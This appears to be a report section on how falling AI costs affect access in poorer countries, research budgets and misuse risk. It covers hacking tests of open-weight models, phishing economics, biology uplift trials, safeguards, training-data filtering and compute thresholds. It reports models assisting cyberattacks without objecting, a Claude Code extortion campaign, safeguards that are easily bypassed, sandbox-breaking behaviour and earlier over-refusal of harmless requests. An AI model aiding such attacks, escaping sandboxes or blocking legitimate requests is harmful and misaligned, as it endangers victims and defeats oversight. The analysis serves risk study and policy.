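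Developers can't easily change a tokenizer after training, because the model has learned to read that tokenizer's tokens. Churchill and Skiena (2026), in *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages*, added single tokens for characters that had previously taken several. They found that a small Llama model's internal response to text in 12 languages was often similar when the text used the new tokens instead of the original ones. This is promising, but it doesn't show that the model's answers stay as good.

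Cheaper AI is little use to people if it answers poorly in their language. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* found lower AI use in countries where most people speak a language with little training text, even after adjusting for income and internet access. Microsoft also attributes part of the recent growth in AI use in South Korea, Thailand and Japan to models' better performance in Asian languages. More than three quarters of the low- and lower-middle-income governments that answered a World Bank survey named weak support for local languages as an important barrier.

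### Small research groups

Research groups with little money have gained most on jobs that involve reading a lot of text. For its 2026 report, the World Bank had GPT-5 sort 6.1 million government contracts by whether and how they involved AI. If each contract took 200 tokens, the job would have cost about $24,500 at GPT-3.5's 2022 price. A model as cheap as Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B could do it for $86, if its labels were accurate enough. Checking the labels has not become cheaper in the same way. A person who spends a minute on each of 1,000 labels needs about 17 hours, which at most wage rates now costs more than running the model.

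Testing the newest systems has become more expensive because the best models cost more to run and tests have moved from single questions to long tasks. In 2022, a group could test GPT-3.5 on MMLU's roughly 14,000 questions for about 140 dollars, at 500 tokens a question. The same number of tokens now costs about 50 cents from a model priced at 7 cents per million tokens. But running GPT-6.2 Astra once on the 500 software repairs in SWE-bench Verified would cost about 1,390 dollars, assuming 2.78 dollars a task as in the 50-round example. Testing eight equally expensive models four times each, the design that Bai and colleagues used, would cost about 44,000 dollars.

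A small group can save money by testing an agent on fewer tasks, but the result is less certain. With 50 tasks instead of 500, one run costs 139 dollars, and the margin of error around a 50% success rate grows from about 4 percentage points to 14, which is too wide to distinguish most leading models. Well-funded institutes and the developers themselves will therefore probably do most of the testing of the newest agents, while smaller groups can study older or open-weight models in depth.

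### Do cheap models let poorer users catch up?

Cheap AI may help poorer countries catch up with rich ones by easing their shortage of experts. A country can take generations to train enough doctors, teachers and agronomists, and a cheap model can offer some of their knowledge much sooner. The World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026) argues that AI could let developing countries achieve in a decade what might otherwise take a century. AI has also spread quickly by historical standards. Lower-income countries adopted steam power about 80 years later than rich ones, electricity about 40 years later, and computers and the internet about 20 years later.

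There are signs that firms in developing countries are catching up, too. One World Bank comparison found that they adopt AI at the same rate as American firms. Another found that developing countries still lag, with wider gaps for more complex uses and between small and large firms.

The opposing case is that the price of AI was never the main obstacle. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* names weak electricity, connectivity, data, skills, management and institutions as the constraints. Fewer than half the people in low-income countries have electricity. A typical smartphone there costs about 60% of a month's income, compared with 4% in high-income countries, and a basic fixed internet subscription costs 29% of monthly income. In Sub-Saharan Africa, nearly nine in ten 10-year-olds cannot read a simple text.

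Even a free chatbot requires a phone and mobile data, which are expensive for people with little money. Teachers in Sierra Leone preferred an AI assistant on WhatsApp to searching the web partly because its answers used less mobile data. After Kenya removed its 16% tax on mobile phones, phone purchases more than tripled. Other changes may have contributed, but the increase suggests that a modest cut in the price of a phone can widen access more than a large cut in the price of tokens.

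Cheap tokens also don't remove the need for local data. An AI tool recommended far too many laboratory tests in Nigeria because its training data reflected medical practice in rich countries, where tests are easy to get. Adapting a model is much cheaper than building one, but it still requires collecting local records and paying people who know how to use them.

For the poorest countries, the evidence favours this second position. Few people there use AI even though the basic chatbots are free, and the trials show the clearest benefits where a service works on an ordinary phone or teachers stay involved. The evidence is more mixed for middle-income countries. Many of their people are online, several of their largest languages now need far fewer extra tokens compared with English, and use is growing at about the same percentage rate as in rich countries. Lower prices probably helped by making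 free chatbots better and local services affordable, but no study has separated their effect from that of better models and wider internet access.

The World Bank warns that AI companies are charging less than their costs to win customers, and that assistants based on language models are already expensive to run at scale. A ministry that builds a tutoring or advice service around one company's model could face higher fees later and find it costly to switch. Open-weight models offer some protection, since other firms can host them, but the share of notable new models with open weights has been falling since 2020.

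## Does falling cost put dangerous capabilities in more hands?

Pilz and colleagues expect dangerous capabilities, such as exploiting software flaws or designing biological weapons, to appear first in the models of the largest investors, because these capabilities probably require very high performance. Falling costs then bring them within reach of many more people. If costs fall 13-fold a year, Emberson and Roodman's average rate, a task that costs $10,000 with the first capable model would cost about $770 after one year and $59 after two.

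Cheaper access leads to more harm only if price was stopping some people from misusing AI and neither the model's safeguards nor better defences stop them now. The extent to which these conditions hold varies greatly between fraud, hacking and biology.

### How fast hacking ability spread in 2026

Tests of hacking ability show how short the wait can be. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart tested Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K3. One test, ExploitBench, measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a complete attack, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, while leading American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

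The agencies also had models attack a simulated company network in a series of steps. According to TechInformed, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the leading American models reached step 28.5. The agencies concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directed it and gave it initial access to the network.

Moonshot released an upgraded model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October and published its weights in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the model matched Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, a model from June, on three new and better-defended simulated networks. Neither model completed the hardest one. A successful run cost about $42, according to Faisal's *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (2026).

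Restricted access, rather than price, kept most people from using Mythos 5. *AI-powered cyber threats* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Clyde & Co, describes the model's launch as an upgrade for selected cyber defenders and providers of critical software. About five months later, anyone could download a model with similar hacking ability, and those without suitable hardware could pay a company to host it.

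### When price is the obstacle

Price matters most for crimes that involve contacting a great many people in the hope that a few respond. A message is worth sending only if it earns more on average than it costs:

expected profit per message = chance of success × average gain − cost per message

Suppose one fraudulent message in 10,000 brings in $500, an average of 5 cents per message. If a model reads 3,000 tokens and writes 500 to personalise each message, the tokens would have cost 12 cents at GPT-4's launch prices in March 2023, and the fraud would have lost money. At GPT-4o mini's prices in July 2024, they would have cost less than a tenth of a cent. For a fraud that earns an average of $5 per message, the price drop would have made almost no difference to profit.

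Tokens were already cheap enough for many such frauds in 2023. Spear phishing, for example, uses messages tailored to trick a particular person into clicking a harmful link or giving away passwords or money. In *Spear Phishing with Large Language Models*, Hazell (2023) used OpenAI's models to write personalised messages for more than 600 British members of Parliament, at a fraction of a cent each. At that price, another tenfold cut saves the sender very little.

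The larger saving is in labour. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) tested four kinds of email on 101 participants, divided into one group for each kind. Generic phishing emails got 12% of recipients to click a link. Emails written by human experts got 54%, as did emails from a program that used language models to research each recipient and write the message. When a person also checked the program's work, the rate was 56%.

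Groups of about 25 people are too small to show whether the program was slightly better or worse than the experts, and clicking on a link doesn't always lead to losing money. But the large gap between personalised and generic emails is unlikely to be due to chance. Heiding and colleagues estimated that automation could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable when the audience is large, mainly because the attacker no longer pays a person to research each target.

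By 2026, most American adults reported receiving scam attempts daily. In AP-NORC's *Fifty-eight percent of adults report receiving scam attempts daily* (2026), 17% of adults said a scam had led them to give away money. Consumer Reports' *2026 Consumer Cyber Readiness Report* (2026), based on a survey of 4,682 adults, also found that 17% had lost money to a scam, including those who later got it back. These figures do not separate AI-written scams from others.

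If people already receive more scam messages than they read, sending more will add few victims. In that case, AI is more likely to raise losses by making each message more convincing, or by holding long conversations that once needed a person. Consumer Reports also blames poorly regulated payment platforms and leaked personal data, neither of which depends on token prices.

### When skill, materials and access matter more

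Tokens are a trivial part of the cost of a biological attack. A laboratory, materials and practice would cost far more, so whether a model can replace an expert's training matters more than the price of tokens.

Language models help novices substantially on computer-based biology tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who could use language models with novices who had only the internet, across eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also outscored experts on three of the four benchmarks with expert results, although the experts had only the internet. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, so the novices were not getting the most out of them.

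The results in a real laboratory were much weaker. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks and attempt five tasks that together modelled a longer laboratory procedure. Four of the 77 novices with language models (5.2%) completed the procedure, compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%).

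The people with models did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. In the task with the largest gap, 69% succeeded with a model and 55% without. When the tasks were pooled, the success rate was an estimated 1.4 times as high with a model, but the uncertainty interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial therefore provides no clear evidence that models help in the laboratory, but it doesn't rule out a doubling of the success rate.

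The two studies may differ because a model can supply facts and plans more easily than manual skill. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, likewise argues that an untrained person's main barrier is often skill rather than knowledge. But the larger trial tested models from mid-2025, which have since been improved on a great deal. Better models might give clearer instructions or spot mistakes from photographs. The trial is good evidence that the models it tested did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, but it is a poor basis for assuming that later models cannot.

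Hacking is different because an agent can do much of the work itself and needs no physical materials. In mid-2025 one person used Anthropic's Claude Code to attack 17 organisations over about three months, according to SmarterArticles' *No Attacker, No Provider* (2026). The model helped break into networks, steal medical and financial records and write ransom demands, some for more than half a million dollars. It mattered because it replaced a team and years of experience, and token prices would hardly have deterred someone demanding such sums.

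Clyde & Co suggests that AI's most immediate effect may be to make existing kinds of attack faster, better and more numerous. Price can matter here because, at $42 per successful run, an attacker could afford to target many small organisations that would not have been worth an expert's time.

### Have cyber incidents risen?

Surveys have so far found no detectable increase in the share of US adults who have experienced a cyber incident. Edelman's *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents* compares polls that Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos ran in June 2026, the month Anthropic launched its leading model, Claude Fable 5, and in September 2026.

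This is evidence against an immediate wave of attacks on the public, but three months is short, and a moderate increase would be hard to detect. A rise in the share of people affected from 10% to 12% between two polls of 1,000 people each would be within the margin of error. People may also not know that someone has stolen their data from a company.

The polls are even weaker evidence about cheap models without effective safeguards. Claude Fable 5 was neither cheap nor open-weight, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights became public only in November. If attackers need several months to put a new model to use, the effects of Kimi K3.1 Pro would not appear until 2027.

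Other records show more activity, but not necessarily more harm. Epoch AI found a spike in July 2026 in serious software flaws disclosed by researchers and companies. It thinks AI almost certainly caused part of the rise, though more people may also have been looking for flaws. Software makers can fix the flaws that are disclosed, so the spike could eventually make software safer.

### Hosted and open-weight models

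A company that runs a model on its own computers can refuse harmful requests, watch for suspicious use, ban customers or withdraw the model. In June 2026 Anthropic suspended access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shortly after their release, when American authorities raised national security concerns, according to the World Economic Forum's *AI speeds cybercrime by exposing flaws, and other cybersecurity news* (2026).

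These controls often work late or block the wrong people. Anthropic stopped the attacker who used Claude Code only after much of the harm had occurred. In *LLM Novice Uplift*, about 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive biological information despite the models' safeguards. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Claude Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, and that Anthropic considers its safeguards as strong as the previous model's. If they are, many of the requests the earlier model blocked were probably harmless.

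Low prices can also make monitoring relatively expensive. If a second model checks every answer for 0.02 cents, it adds almost nothing to the cost of a 30-cent answer but raises the cost of a 0.04-cent answer by half. The number of agents to monitor could also become very large. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites an estimate that the AI chips shipped through 2027 could run 30 to 170 million agents at once on leading models, or almost 2 billion on cheaper ones.

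A provider can strengthen weak controls on a hosted model. AISI notes that users can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model and that nobody can recall the copies. Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B and Llama 3.2 3B cost almost the same in late 2024, but Google could still shut off Gemini, while Meta could no longer control downloaded copies of Llama.

Some open-weight models offer little resistance even before anyone modifies them. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 helped with attacks without objecting. According to Faisal, Kimi K3.1 Pro refused no tasks when AISI tested it through an API, as customers would use it. Hosting therefore protects the public only if the host uses its controls. If one host bans a customer from an open-weight model, the customer can also move to another host, which is impossible when only one company has the weights.

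### What filtering changed in Kimi K3.1 Pro

A developer can try to make a model less dangerous before releasing its weights. Reuters' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026) reports that Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data to try to keep the model from extending what freely available models could do.

The table shows results from Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, reported by Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

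| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the filtering | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

Filtering doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but removed only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3. An attacker's costs would rise by even less. If every attempt costs $10, the expected cost of one success rises from about $11.05 to $12.35.

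By this test, Moonshot achieved its stated aim. Without filtering, Kimi K3.1 Pro would have been better at hacking than DeepSeek's open-weight model, and with filtering it was slightly worse. One developer can achieve little alone, however, because an attacker could use DeepSeek's model instead. AISI's later tests also cast doubt on whether Moonshot met its aim outside its own test. AISI called the filtered model the first open-weight model to match Mythos 5 on its simulated networks.

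Filtering had a limited effect, probably for two reasons. First, attacking software requires many of the same skills as writing and repairing it, and Moonshot was trying to improve those skills. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming agents, the released model scored 65.7%, close to Claude Opus 5.5's 66.4%. Second, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more training after the initial stage. Filtering that later training might not have removed what Kimi K3 had already learned.

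Filtering may work better for knowledge that is rare and separate from useful skills, such as specialised facts about dangerous organisms. Small models are already poor at recalling rare facts, so leaving those facts out should do less harm to their general ability. But anyone with the weights and suitable data can train the model further, and the Kimi figures don't show how much it would cost to restore the lost ability.

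### Why rules based on training computation lose coverage

Several laws use the amount of computation in training to decide which models need extra oversight. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, set its threshold for frontier models at 10^26. Such thresholds are easy to apply because a developer can estimate the number of operations before training begins, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do.

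The same number of operations produces a more capable model every year. Suppose a dangerous capability first appears in a model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train. Epoch AI estimates that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of six each year. At that rate, a developer could reach this one with 10^25 operations after about 1.7 years (log 20 / log 6). If the computation fell only threefold a year, it would take 2.7 years. After that, a new model could have the capability without being covered by a rule that applies only above 10^25 operations.

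Distillation and longer reasoning can shorten this time further. Limits on chips may give developers another reason to economise. Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, said a lack of computing power forced the company to focus on research and efficiency (Fortune, 2026).

Governments could lower the threshold as efficiency improves, but the rule would soon cover many ordinary developers. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a threshold of 10^25 operations would have to fall to about 4.6 × 10^22 after three years. That is about a fifteenth of what Meta used to train Llama 3 8B, a small model by 2024 standards.

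A fixed threshold for training computation can still catch new dangers if they appear first in the largest models. It may cover more models each year as leading developers spend more on training. But it misses later models that use less computation to match what the leaders could do a few years earlier. Pilz and colleagues therefore argue that overseeing the largest developers can address the most severe risks "at least for a time". A regulator could use the threshold to decide which models to test first, then apply rules about a dangerous capability to any model that has it, however little computation went into training.

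### The defensive head start

Pilz and colleagues argue that if the largest developers discover a dangerous capability first, they can warn governments and use their better models to build defences before weaker models catch up. Governments could require these developers to test for such capabilities and share what they find.

Something like this happened in cybersecurity in 2026. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to its Mythos models to find flaws in important software. Epoch AI cites Anthropic's count of more than 10,000 serious flaws found by the project. The US government's cyber defence agency was also using Mythos to search government software for flaws, according to a Reuters story summarised in ThreatBeat's *Cyber Briefing* (2026).

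The head start may be too short for defenders to find flaws and for users to install the fixes. AISI estimated in July that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind on cyber tasks, and its December results suggest that the gap has held. Suppose defenders find a flaw after one month, the software's maker takes three more months to release a fix, and half of the remaining users install it every two months. About 70% of users would still be exposed if an equally capable open-weight model appeared after five months, compared with about 6% if it appeared after twelve.

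Slow repairs to software are already a problem, even without better AI. Verizon's 2026 study of more than 22,000 confirmed data breaches, cited by Clyde & Co, found that attackers got in through software flaws in 31% of them and through stolen passwords or other credentials in 13%. Some of those flaws were probably unknown at the time, but finding flaws faster will do little for organisations that take months to install fixes. A published fix can also help attackers work out what the flaw was.

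Small organisations are also at a disadvantage because a programme for selected defenders is unlikely to include a village clinic or a local water company. Cheaper models can help them afford to test their own systems, but someone still has to repair the flaws the tests find, and an attacker needs only one unrepaired flaw. Cheap models will therefore probably help most where suppliers can repair software centrally and install the fix automatically.

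For some harms, a better model may not provide a good defence. Pilz and colleagues warn that biotechnology may greatly favour the attacker. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers in a day, while a new vaccine takes months or years to test, manufacture and distribute. Pilz and colleagues want governments to prepare ways of restricting the capability in such cases before it spreads. Controls on materials and laboratories may last longer than controls on models, because they would still work after a model's weights became public.
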